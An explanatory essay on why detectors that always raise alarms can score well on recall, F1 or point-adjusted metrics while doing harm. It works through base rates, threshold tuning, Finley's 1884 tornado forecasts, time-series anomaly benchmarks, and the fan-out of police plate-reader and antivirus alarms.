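# Why a detector that always raises the alarm can score well and still do harm

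## Detectors, alarms and what they are measured by

A detector checks cases one at a time and either raises an alarm or stays silent. Examples include smoke alarms, cancer screening tests, spam filters, programs that check computer networks for intruders, and the AI systems that companies use to find dangerous messages. The cases it is meant to catch are usually a minority, often a tiny one, and somebody has to act on the alarms.

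The simplest detector, the always-alarm policy, raises the alarm on every input. It never misses a real case, so it gets a perfect score on a test that counts only misses. But its alarms carry no information, because it produces the same output for dangerous and harmless cases. Those alarms can still do harm, because an alarm usually has consequences. It often leads to escalation, which means passing the case to a person, an authority or a stronger system for action. It may also trigger several separate actions or notices at once, such as a locked account, a message to a supervisor and a call to the police. The number of these is the alarm's fan-out, and each one has a downside.

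### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most detectors compute a score and raise the alarm when it is above a cut-off, called the threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, explains this with a spam filter that gives each email a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the email is spam. If the threshold is 0.5, two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51 both go to the spam folder. Raising the threshold to 0.95 means that only the first goes there, even though the scores are the same.

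Every case then ends in one of four ways, depending on what it really was and what the detector did.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Real case | Caught case (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| Harmless case | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence (true negative) |

For the spam filter, a miss is junk in the inbox and a false alarm is a genuine email in the spam folder. Most people would rather delete some junk than lose an email from the hospital, so they'd want a high threshold. A cancer screening programme has reason to want a low one. Google advises against a threshold of 0.5 where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, or where real cases are very rare.

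### Recall, false-alarm rate, precision and base rate

Recall is the share of real cases on which the detector raises an alarm. Doctors call it sensitivity.

recall = caught cases ÷ (caught cases + misses)

The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases on which the detector raises an alarm.

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)

Medical papers tend to report specificity rather than the false-alarm rate. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which the test raises no alarm, so a specificity of 98% means a false-alarm rate of 2%.

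Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases. Its medical name is positive predictive value.

precision = caught cases ÷ (caught cases + false alarms)

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real. It describes the cases that reach the detector, and the detector does not affect it.

base rate = real cases ÷ all cases

A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm. It is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false, which may be well over 90% for the same detector. Even specialists use the term in both senses. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), about programs that search computer logs for break-ins, defines the rate in the first sense but elsewhere uses a 50% false-alarm rate to mean that half the alarms are false.

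### What happens when the threshold comes down

Lowering the threshold from any setting flags more cases, some real and some harmless. Recall and the false-alarm rate therefore rise together, or at best one of them stays the same.

England's bowel cancer screening programme is lowering its threshold for a positive test from 120 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool to 80. People aged 50 to 74 post a stool sample to a laboratory, which measures the blood in it. Anyone above the threshold is invited for further tests, often a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026), modellers at the University of Sheffield expect 36% more positive results a year, leading to the detection of 663 more cancers and 2,017 more high-risk polyps. NHS England's *NHS to detect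 and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026) reports that about 2 in 100 participants currently need further testing, and that this should rise to 3 in 100.

*Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening*, which used a pilot with 27,238 participants, estimated that the old threshold of 120 identifies 47.8% of cancers. A threshold of 20 would identify 82.2%, but it would also send 7.8% of all participants for a colonoscopy.

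Those are estimates of what a lower threshold would do. *Faecal immunochemical tests (FIT) versus colonoscopy for surveillance after screening and polypectomy* reports measured results for nearly 6,000 people, who took up to three yearly tests. Lowering the threshold from 40 micrograms to 10 raised recall for cancer over the three years from 58.6% to 72.4%, and the false-alarm rate from 13.6% to 28.9%. The study had only 29 cancers, so the lower threshold caught 21 instead of 17, while roughly 900 more people got a positive result. Some of those people probably stood to benefit anyway, since doctors found advanced adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about a fifth of the people they examined who were positive at the higher threshold. Whether catching four more cancers justifies 900 more positives depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of a false alarm,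 which neither rate measures.

If the threshold falls below every possible score, everybody who returns a kit gets a colonoscopy, and recall and the false-alarm rate are both 100%. Any detector with an adjustable threshold can be set to this always-alarm policy. At the opposite extreme, the detector flags nothing and both rates are zero. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of monitors that look for errors in written reasoning, notes that flagging everything or flagging nothing is enough to maximise either sensitivity or specificity. A perfect figure for one of them alone is therefore no evidence that a detector works.

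Axelsson compares detectors with one that ignores its input and tosses a coin. The coin-tossing detector raises the alarm on half of the real cases and half of the harmless ones, so its recall and false-alarm rate are both 50%. A weighted coin can make both rates 20%, or both 90%. Always raising the alarm is like using a coin that always comes up heads, which makes both rates 100%. A detector worth having must do better than these coins, which means its recall must be higher than its false-alarm rate.

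### Two detectors on the same day

Suppose a service receives 10,000 cases a day. Ten of them are real and 9,990 are harmless, so the base rate is 0.1%. The service's team can check 100 cases a day.

Detector A always raises the alarm. Detector B has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it catches 8 of the 10 real cases and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,990 harmless ones, for a total of about 108 alarms.

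| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught cases | 10 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 2 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Correct silences | 0 | about 9,890 |
| Total alarms | 10,000 | about 108 |
| Recall | 10 ÷ 10 = 100% | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| Precision | 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% | 8 ÷ 108 = about 7.4% |

### Why precision depends on the base rate and recall does not

Detector B's precision is low even though its false-alarm rate is only 1%. More than nine in ten of its alarms are false because negative cases far outnumber positive ones. It raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,990) and 8 correct ones (80% of 10).

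If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are real on another day, the same Detector B catches 800 of them and raises a false alarm on 90 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Its recall is still 80%, because recall is the fraction of real cases caught and doesn't depend on the number of harmless cases. Its precision rises from 7.4% to about 90%, because precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct, and real cases now account for more of the alarms.

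In symbols, with *p* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

For Detector A, *r* and *f* are both 1, so the formula reduces to precision = *p*. An alarm from Detector A doesn't change the chance that a case is real. The same is true of all the coin-tossing detectors, because their *r* and *f* are equal and cancel out.

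Using odds makes the calculation easier to do mentally. The odds that a case is real after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by *r* ÷ *f*. On the service's ordinary day, the odds before an alarm are 1 to 999. Detector B's multiplier is 80, which gives 80 to 999, or about one real case for every twelve or thirteen false alarms. Detector A's multiplier is 1, so its alarm leaves the odds at 1 to 999.

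The share of a test's positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites a calculation from Germany's Robert Koch Institute for a rapid coronavirus test with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. If 5 in 10,000 people are infected, only 2.0% of positive results are correct, compared with 81.6% if 1,000 in 10,000 are infected.

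When the events a detector looks for are very rare, it needs an extremely low false-alarm rate for most of its alarms to be real. Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving a trace in about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson acknowledges that his break-in figures are assumptions, but no plausible change to them would make a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate useful.

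Detectors built for or from AI systems also have low precision when real cases are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) concerns attacks on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. With the threshold set for 80% recall, one of its detectors has a precision of 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs are real attacks, and 0.40% when 0.1% are. *HALLMARK* (2026) examines language models as checkers of citations. At a base rate of 2%, the now-dated GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 entries it flags are false alarms. In the same setting, two DeepSeek models have a recall of at least 89% but a precision below 3%, compared with 2% for a policy of always raising the alarm.

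People find this hard, including those whose work depends on it. Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. Of these participants, 65.1% got the easiest problem wrong and 93.0% got the hardest wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The survey was small, online and unsupervised, but earlier research had found much the same. One common error is to mistake recall for precision, by assuming that because a test detects 80% of infected people, a positive result means an 80% chance of infection. Most people find counts, such as 8 real cases among 108 alarms, easier to work with than percentages.

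Recall doesn't depend on the base rate if only the number of real cases changes, but in practice the kind of case often changes too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that hospital patients tend to have advanced disease, which is easy to detect, while a family doctor sees more early and borderline cases. A test developed in a hospital will typically have lower recall and a lower false-alarm rate when a family doctor uses it.

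A detector's published recall and false-alarm rate may not hold on different cases. *HALLMARK* treats both rates as fixed and concludes that a benchmark's ranking of tools holds at any base rate. That follows if the cases in use resemble those in the benchmark, which is a large assumption. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an infection test. It has 97% recall and a 3% false-alarm rate in a study comparing hospital patients who have the infection with patients from an unrelated clinic, but 72% and 8% in a study of the general population. At a base rate of 10%, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first figures and 50% on the second.

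The choice of harmless cases can shift the results just as much. At its 80% recall setting, the detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* raises a false alarm on 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and on 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

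## Scores and test sets that reward alarming on everything

A detector that always raises the alarm has perfect recall on any test. Most of its other scores depend on the test set's base rate, which the test's designers choose.

### What the policy scores

Suppose a share *p* of the cases in a test set warrant an alarm. A detector that always raises the alarm catches all of them and is never correctly silent, so *p* determines its result on each of the common scores.

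| Score | Always-alarm policy | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | *p* | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy | *p* | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| F1 | 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) | 0.002 | 0.182 | 0.667 | 0.947 |
| F2 | 5*p* ÷ (1 + 4*p*) | 0.005 | 0.357 | 0.833 | 0.978 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
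| Matthews correlation | 0 ÷ 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. In counts:

F1 = 2 × caught cases ÷ (2 × caught cases + false alarms + misses)

F2 is for people who worry more about misses. It gives each miss four times the weight of a false alarm:

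F2 = 5 × caught cases ÷ (5 × caught cases + 4 × misses + false alarms)

*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) gives the general formula, which replaces the 4 with β² and the 5 with 1 + β². The number β sets the balance between precision and recall. When β is 0 the score equals precision, and as β grows the score approaches recall. Because the always-alarm policy has perfect recall, every increase in β brings it closer to a perfect score.

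Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Youden's J is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two contain the same information. The Matthews correlation measures how strongly alarms correlate with real cases, on a scale from −1 to 1.

A detector that always raises the alarm has perfect recall. Its precision, accuracy, F1 and F2 are low only if real cases are rare in the test set. If 90% of the test cases are real, it gets an excellent-looking F1 of 0.947 without reading its input.

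Balanced accuracy and J show that always raising the alarm is no better than chance, whatever the base rate, because they score real and harmless cases separately and weight the two groups equally. The policy gets every real case right and every harmless case wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. That can look like half marks to a reader who doesn't know that a coin toss gets the same score.

The Matthews correlation is undefined for a policy that always raises the alarm. A correlation needs two things that vary, and the policy's output is constant, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Some software reports 0 instead, which is the score expected from a coin toss.

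### Finley's tornadoes

Arguments about these scores go back to 1884, when the problem was the opposite policy of never raising the alarm. That spring, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools Finley's results into one table.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
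|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28 | 72 |
| No warning | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6% overall. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Always warning would have been right 1.8% of the time. Whichever of these constant answers matches the more common kind of case gets the higher accuracy, so always alarming scores better than never alarming on a test set where most cases are real.

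Gilbert's first remedy was to leave out the 2,680 occasions with neither a warning nor a tornado. He divided the 28 correctly forecast tornadoes by the 123 occasions with a warning, a tornado or both, which gives 0.228. On this measure, never warning scores zero and always warning scores the base rate, 0.018. Forecasters still use it, and call it the threat score or critical success index. It always ranks detectors in the same order as F1, so it shares F1's weakness when real cases are common.

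The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied to Finley the same year in a paper in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Peirce supposed that an infallible forecaster makes a share *i* of the forecasts and a random guesser makes the rest, predicting a tornado in a share *q* of them. Recall is *i* + (1 − *i*) × *q*. The infallible forecaster never raises a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate is (1 − *i*) × *q*. Recall minus the false-alarm rate is *i*, which Peirce took as the measure of success.

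Peirce's score, which medical researchers call Youden's J, is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Finley's recall was 28 ÷ 51, or 0.549, and his false-alarm rate was 72 ÷ 2,752, or 0.026, so he scores 0.523. His table looks like that of a forecaster who was infallible on 52% of occasions and guessed on the other 48%. A forecaster who always warns, or never does, scores zero. According to Murphy, later meteorologists rediscovered Peirce's score, or something very close to it, at least twice.

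Peirce's score is lenient in another way, though. When events are rare, correct silences are so numerous that the false-alarm rate stays near zero and the score ends up close to recall. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, includes this caveat. Finley's score of 0.523 is barely below his recall of 0.549, even though 72 of his 100 warnings were false. The score is good at exposing a detector with no skill, but it can fail to expose one that has some skill and still raises far too many false alarms.

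In 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that does react to this. It is the square of what people now call the Matthews correlation, and Murphy shows that it is the product of two differences. The first is Peirce's, recall minus the false-alarm rate. The second is precision minus the share of unflagged cases that are real. For Finley the second difference is 0.280 − 0.009 = 0.271, which lowers the product to 0.142. The always-alarm policy has no Matthews correlation because it leaves no cases unflagged, so the second difference can't be calculated.

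Doolittle called Finley's percentage a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations". In 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen went further and said that no single number could express what a forecast was worth.

### Why tuning for F1 can lead to alarming on everything

F1 was meant to improve on accuracy for rare cases. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues give the usual reason: if 5 cases in 100 are real, a detector that never alarms is 95% accurate but has an F1 of zero. This fixes the problem Gilbert found. But F1 doesn't prevent the opposite problem, because a developer who tunes a detector for the highest F1 may end up with one that always alarms.

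Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy proved this in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) for a detector that gives every case the same score. Such a detector cannot tell cases apart, so the only choice left is how many to flag.

The proof is short. Let *n* be the number of cases, *a* the number of real ones and *c* the number flagged. The base rate is *p* = *a* ÷ *n*. The flagged cases are no likelier to be real than any others, so on average *c* × *p* of them are. The bottom line of the F1 formula counts every caught case twice, every false alarm once and every miss once. Caught cases plus false alarms make *c*, and caught cases plus misses make *a*, so the bottom line is always *a* + *c*. Therefore:

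expected F1 = 2 × *c* × *p* ÷ (*a* + *c*)

If there is at least one real case, *c* ÷ (*a* + *c*) increases with *c*. Expected F1 is therefore highest when every case is flagged (*c* = *n*), where it equals 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), as in the table above.

If 100 of 1,000 cases are real, a detector that flags 100 cases at random has an expected F1 of 0.10. Flagging 500 at random raises it to 0.167, and flagging all 1,000 raises it to 0.182. Precision averages 10% however many cases the detector flags, while recall rises with the number flagged, so extra alarms raise the expected F1.

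A related result applies to most detectors, which are at least somewhat informative. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is exactly half of the best F1 the detector can reach, so weaker detectors get lower thresholds. To maximise F1, a strong detector with a best F1 of 0.9 should flag anything with a probability of at least 45%. A weak one with a best F1 of 0.2 should flag anything above 10%, and about nine in ten of the cases just over that threshold will be false alarms.

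On a single task with rare cases, the poor score would reveal the problem. Lipton and colleagues found that averaging scores can hide it. They built a system that assigns subject headings to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms, then set a separate threshold for each heading to maximise macro F1, the plain average of all the headings' F1 scores. The system assigned several very rare headings, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. It had no useful evidence about which articles concerned platypuses, so the best available policy was to predict that heading for all of them. The highest F1 it could get for the heading was below 0.0005, but one low score hardly changes an average over thousands of headings.

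The researchers saw no such irregularities when they pooled all the decisions and maximised a single F1. Pooling makes every needless "Platypus" count against the total. A filter that looks for dozens of kinds of harm and reports an average F1 could have the same irregularities in its rarest categories.

The theorem is about expected F1, but real tuning uses a finite sample. Lipton and colleagues simulated tuning a useless detector 10,000 times at each of several base rates, with a million cases per run. At higher base rates, the tuned detector usually flagged almost everything, as the theorem predicts. At low base rates, it often flagged almost nothing, because a few lucky hits among the top-scoring cases gave a higher F1 than flagging every case. Tuning a useless detector for F1 on rare cases can therefore produce far too many alarms or almost none.

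### Detectors A and B on a balanced test set

Suppose a team is comparing two detectors for a service where one case in a thousand is real. Detector A always raises the alarm. Detector B has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The team first tests them on 1,000 cases, half of them real. Detector A catches all 500 real cases and raises 500 false alarms. Detector B catches 400, misses 100 and raises 5 false alarms.

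| | A, half real | B, half real | A, 1 in 1,000 real | B, 1 in 1,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Precision | 50% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 89.5% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.884 | 0.002 | 0.136 |
| F2 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.005 | 0.270 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Matthews correlation | undefined | 0.80 | undefined | 0.24 |

On the balanced set, detector A, which ignores its input, has higher recall than B but a clearly lower F1. Its F2 is slightly higher, at 0.833 to B's 0.832. A team that cares most about misses could reasonably pick F2 as its main score, and would then choose A.

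At the service's true base rate, B's F2 is more than fifty times A's. But B's precision drops from 98.8% in testing to 7.4%, because almost every case is now harmless. Its Matthews correlation also falls, from 0.80 to 0.24, but J is the same in both settings and so doesn't reflect the change.

At the true base rate, accuracy has the opposite fault of rewarding a detector that never raises the alarm. Such a detector would get 99.9%, while B gets 99.0%. Finley's tornado forecasts raised the same problem.

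### Test sets with too many real cases

The larger the share of real cases in a test set, the better the always-alarm policy scores. It scores higher than Detector B on F2 once real cases make up just under half of the set, on F1 at about 80%, and on accuracy at about 83%. When 90% of cases are real, the always-alarm policy has an F1 of 0.947 and Detector B has 0.888.

Test designers have decent reasons to inflate the share of real cases. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a test set with 500 real cases would need half a million cases in total, and somebody would have to check and label them. Collecting 500 real cases and adding a similar number of harmless ones takes far less work. Recall and the false-alarm rate can still be accurate if the test cases resemble those in use, and anyone can then combine them with the true base rate to calculate precision.

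The correction is only as accurate as the measured false-alarm rate. Five false alarms in 500 harmless cases suggest a rate of 1%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At the service's base rate, Detector B's precision would then be between 3% and 20%, so the team checking the alarms would see between about 4 and about 30 false alarms for each real case.

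Axelsson made this case for intrusion detection in 2000, when researchers mostly compared programs by how many attacks they caught and how rarely they raised false alarms. A detector that catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set split evenly between attacks and normal activity, but only about 2% in his hypothetical installation, where attacks are much rarer.

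Axelsson also calculated that recall has little effect on precision when break-ins are that rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, cutting recall from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to about 58%. A hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate lowers it far more. A research team would therefore usually gain more from reducing false alarms than from raising recall by the last few points.

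In an extreme version of this design, every case in the test set is harmful. This is a natural way to test a detector, because people want to know whether it catches attacks, tumours or threats, and they already have examples of those. With no harmless cases there can be no false alarms, so any detector that raises an alarm at all has 100% precision. The always-alarm policy therefore gets a perfect score on recall, precision, accuracy, F1 and F2, while Detector B gets 80% for recall and 0.889 for F1.

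Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, Youden's J or balanced accuracy from a test set that has no harmless cases. Adding clean controls, which are harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, makes these calculations possible.

### Credit for a whole event

In time-series anomaly detection, one scoring rule rewarded uninformative alarms even on test sets with plenty of harmless data. Detectors in this field monitor a stream of readings, such as those from a spacecraft or a server, and flag the moments when something is wrong. A fault usually lasts a while, so anomalous readings come in runs.

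In 2018, Xu and colleagues introduced a scoring rule called point adjustment, under which a detector that flags one moment of a fault gets credit for detecting every moment of it. This makes some sense, because one warning during a fault may be all an engineer needs. False alarms are still counted moment by moment.

In a hypothetical recording of 10,000 readings, five faults last 200 readings each, so 10% of the readings are faulty. A detector flags 2% of the readings at random. On average, it flags 20 of the 1,000 faulty readings and 180 of the 9,000 normal ones, which gives a precision of 10%, a recall of 2% and an F1 of about 0.03.

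Each fault spans 200 readings, so the detector has about a 98% chance of flagging at least one reading in a given fault. It hits all five faults about nine times in ten. When it does, point adjustment credits it with detecting all 1,000 faulty readings but counts only 180 false alarms. This gives it a precision of 85%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.92.

This rule rewards a policy that raises a few alarms at random. Those alarms give an engineer as little information as constant ones would, but they can score far better. The rule doesn't raise the always-alarm policy's score, because that policy already has credit for every faulty moment, and its 9,000 false alarms keep its F1 at 0.182.

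In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), Kim and colleagues gave each moment in the field's own benchmarks a random score. After point adjustment, these random scores beat the published methods on most of the datasets. The field had relied on point-adjusted results for years of apparent progress.

Without the adjustment, their random score has an F1 of 0.190 on the test data from the Mars rover Curiosity, where 10.5% of the readings are anomalous, and 0.227 on the data from the SMAP satellite, where 12.8% are. These are exactly the scores that 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) gives for the always-alarm policy, and several published methods barely beat them. The scores match because researchers in this field commonly report each detector's F1 at its best threshold, and Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold for a useless detector is one that flags everything.

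Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, trace the problem to the order of the calculation. The rule changes the detector's output before calculating precision, so one lucky hit on a long fault counts as hundreds of correct alarms. Calculating precision before the adjustment would avoid this. They prefer a composite score that calculates recall per fault and precision per moment, on which the random detector in the example above would get about 0.18 instead of 0.92.

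Other repairs make the credit harder to earn. One requires an alarm within the first few moments of a fault. Kim and colleagues proposed another, PA%K, which gives credit for the whole fault only if the detector flags more than K% of it. With K at 20, a detector that flags 2% of the readings at random would almost never qualify, but the always-alarm policy would qualify every time. Under PA%K, only false alarms would lower that policy's score.

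Point adjustment remained in use for some time after it was criticized. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) reported that most methods still used it, and gave results with point adjustment, without it and with PA%K. Sarfraz and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, called the adjusted F1 "flawed and commonly used" but included it for completeness. *RATFM* (2025), which presents a time-series anomaly detector, left out point adjustment on the ground that it often gives unrealistically high recall.

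Several of the newer scores don't require choosing a threshold. They are calculated by plotting one rate against another across all thresholds and taking the area under the curve. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, and a detector that scores at random gets an area of about 0.5. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the same detector gets an area roughly equal to the base rate. VUS-ROC and VUS-PR are versions of these that allow some leeway around the edges of a fault. Affiliation-F1 gives credit for alarms that are close to a fault in time.

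In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors with no skill could still do well on the replacements. These detectors produced random scores, random walks, isolated spikes or the same score at every moment. Lyu ran them on 250 recordings and compared them with six real detectors. A no-skill detector succeeded on a recording if it reached 90% of the best real detector's score. Lyu also varied the number of attempts, because researchers often run a method several times and report the best result.

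| Score | Succeeds with one random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11% of recordings | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, with K at 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The metrics proposed to replace point-adjusted F1 work when a no-skill detector gets only one attempt. With 41 attempts, no-skill detectors succeed on about 76% of recordings under point-adjusted F1, and affiliation-F1, one of the replacements, is even easier to fool. A single random attempt already has a median affiliation-F1 of 0.68, so it needs little luck to reach a top score.

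A random detector will eventually get a good ROC score if it is tried enough times. Each of these recordings contains only one fault, and whether the random scores are high during that fault varies a lot from attempt to attempt. Precision-recall scores are harder to raise this way because a random detector's precision stays near the base rate, which has a median of 0.34% in these recordings.

That protection weakens as real cases become more common. On NAB, a benchmark with a median base rate of 10%, the best of 41 no-skill attempts succeeded under VUS-PR on a quarter of the recordings. The quality of the real detectors also matters. On a set of server recordings where those detectors did especially well, the no-skill attempts mostly failed whichever score Lyu used.

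The constant detector was the most effective of the no-skill detectors on only one score, a precision-recall score called range-AUC-PR. The no-skill detectors' best scores there had a median of 0.51, level with the best real detectors. Lyu attributes this to the real detectors' poor results on range-AUC-PR, and advises checking that they score well above the base rate before relying on that measure.

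## How one alarm becomes many actions

Recall, precision and the other scores count an alarm once, whatever it sets off. A false alarm that emails a reviewer and one that sends armed police to a school each count as one false positive. The harm they do differs because of fan-out, the separate actions and notices that follow from a single alarm.

A single alert from a police licence-plate reader can lead to many actions. Cameras on poles or patrol cars photograph passing plates, and software alerts officers when a plate matches one on a "hot list" of vehicles that police want to find. In Oakland, California, officers who receive an alert about a vehicle linked to a felony broadcast it or email it to colleagues, who then search the area. According to the police report in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026), they sometimes also ask for plain-clothes officers and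 a helicopter. If a patrol finds the car, the stop can lead to further actions. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) describes "high-risk" stops, in which officers call for backup, air support and a supervisor, draw their weapons and order people out of the car.

In other settings, software takes the first steps without human approval. A fraud detector may block a card and text the cardholder, an antivirus program may quarantine a file, and a message filter may lock an account and send a report to an authority. Each step can lead to more work, such as when the locked-out customer appeals or the authority opens an inquiry.

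### How many actions to expect

The expected number of actions is the number of alarms multiplied by the average number of actions per alarm. With *p* for the base rate:

actions = cases × (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate) × actions per alarm

The part in brackets is the share of all cases that set off an alarm. The earlier service has ten real cases among 10,000 a day. If each alarm locks an account and notifies the user, a supervisor, a safety team and the police, it leads to five actions.

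Detector A, which always raises the alarm: 10,000 × (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 1) × 5 = 50,000 actions a day

Detector B, with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate: 10,000 × (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01) × 5 = about 540 actions a day

Only 50 of Detector A's 50,000 actions and 40 of Detector B's 540 concern a real case. Every alarm leads to five actions, so these shares still equal the detectors' precision, but the workload is five times as large. The service's team can check 100 cases a day, so it could nearly keep up with Detector B's 108 alarms, but not with 540 notices if each one enters someone's queue as a new item.

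Reducing fan-out cuts the load without reducing recall, whereas raising the threshold usually loses some recall. If Detector B sent one notice per alarm instead of five, its load would drop from 540 notices to 108, and it would still catch the same eight cases.

The number of actions per alarm is harder to estimate when actions set off other actions. Suppose an alarm directly starts *k* actions, and each action leads on average to *b* more. The total is *k* × (1 + *b* + *b*² + …), which equals *k* ÷ (1 − *b*) if *b* is below 1. With five direct actions, a *b* of 0.5 gives ten actions per alarm and a *b* of 0.8 gives 25. If *b* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the chain ends only when someone stops it or the people and machines in it reach their capacity.

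### One car, many alerts

Oakland's 290 plate-reading cameras from Flock Safety generated 1,099,837 alerts in 2025, about 3,000 a day. More than 620,000 were for stolen plates, and about 331,000 came from lists that other police agencies had created and shared with Oakland.

The number of wanted vehicles was certainly much smaller than the number of alerts. The same plate can pass several cameras in a day, or one camera several times. Critics quoted by Carscoops (2026) say a single stolen car may trigger alerts for weeks, and one of them, Bryan Culbertson, put the figure at 70 alerts for every car stolen. That probably exaggerates the duplication, since most of the alerts were for stolen plates, and thieves also take plates without taking the car.

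In August and September 2025, cameras inside Los Angeles patrol cars produced 50,183 alerts from 5,911 different plates, or about 8.5 alerts per plate. The police response caused some of the repeats. When several patrol cars converged on one vehicle, each car's camera read the plate and raised another alert. About a tenth of the patrol cars also had a second camera, on the roof, that sent its own alert for the same plate, but the count excludes those alerts.

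Duplicates also made the records less accurate. Officers from different cars entered different outcomes for the same incident, and the auditors found 1,182 alerts whose recorded outcome did not match what had happened. Any estimate of the system's precision based on those records would be unreliable.

False alarms can also affect the same person repeatedly. In Roseville, another Californian city with Flock cameras, the software misread a 9 on one man's plate as an 8 at least six times, according to the Davis Vanguard. He removed a plate cover that officials suspected of causing the problem, but the false alerts continued. A false-alarm rate is an average over all drivers, so it can look low even if one driver is flagged every few weeks.

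Oakland's police dealt with the volume by leaving alerts for stolen plates and stolen vehicles switched off. The department said it could not respond to these alerts on top of its emergency calls. They made up about three in five of the year's 1.1 million alerts, so officers received far fewer than the total. With these alerts off, a stolen car that passes a camera gets no police response unless it is wanted for another reason, even when the camera reads the plate correctly.

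### Actions that are hard to undo

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update to its virus descriptions, version 5958. One of the descriptions matched svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, warned that McAfee's software was identifying a valid system file as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. The mistake was understandable, because malware often injects itself into that process, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted the same day.

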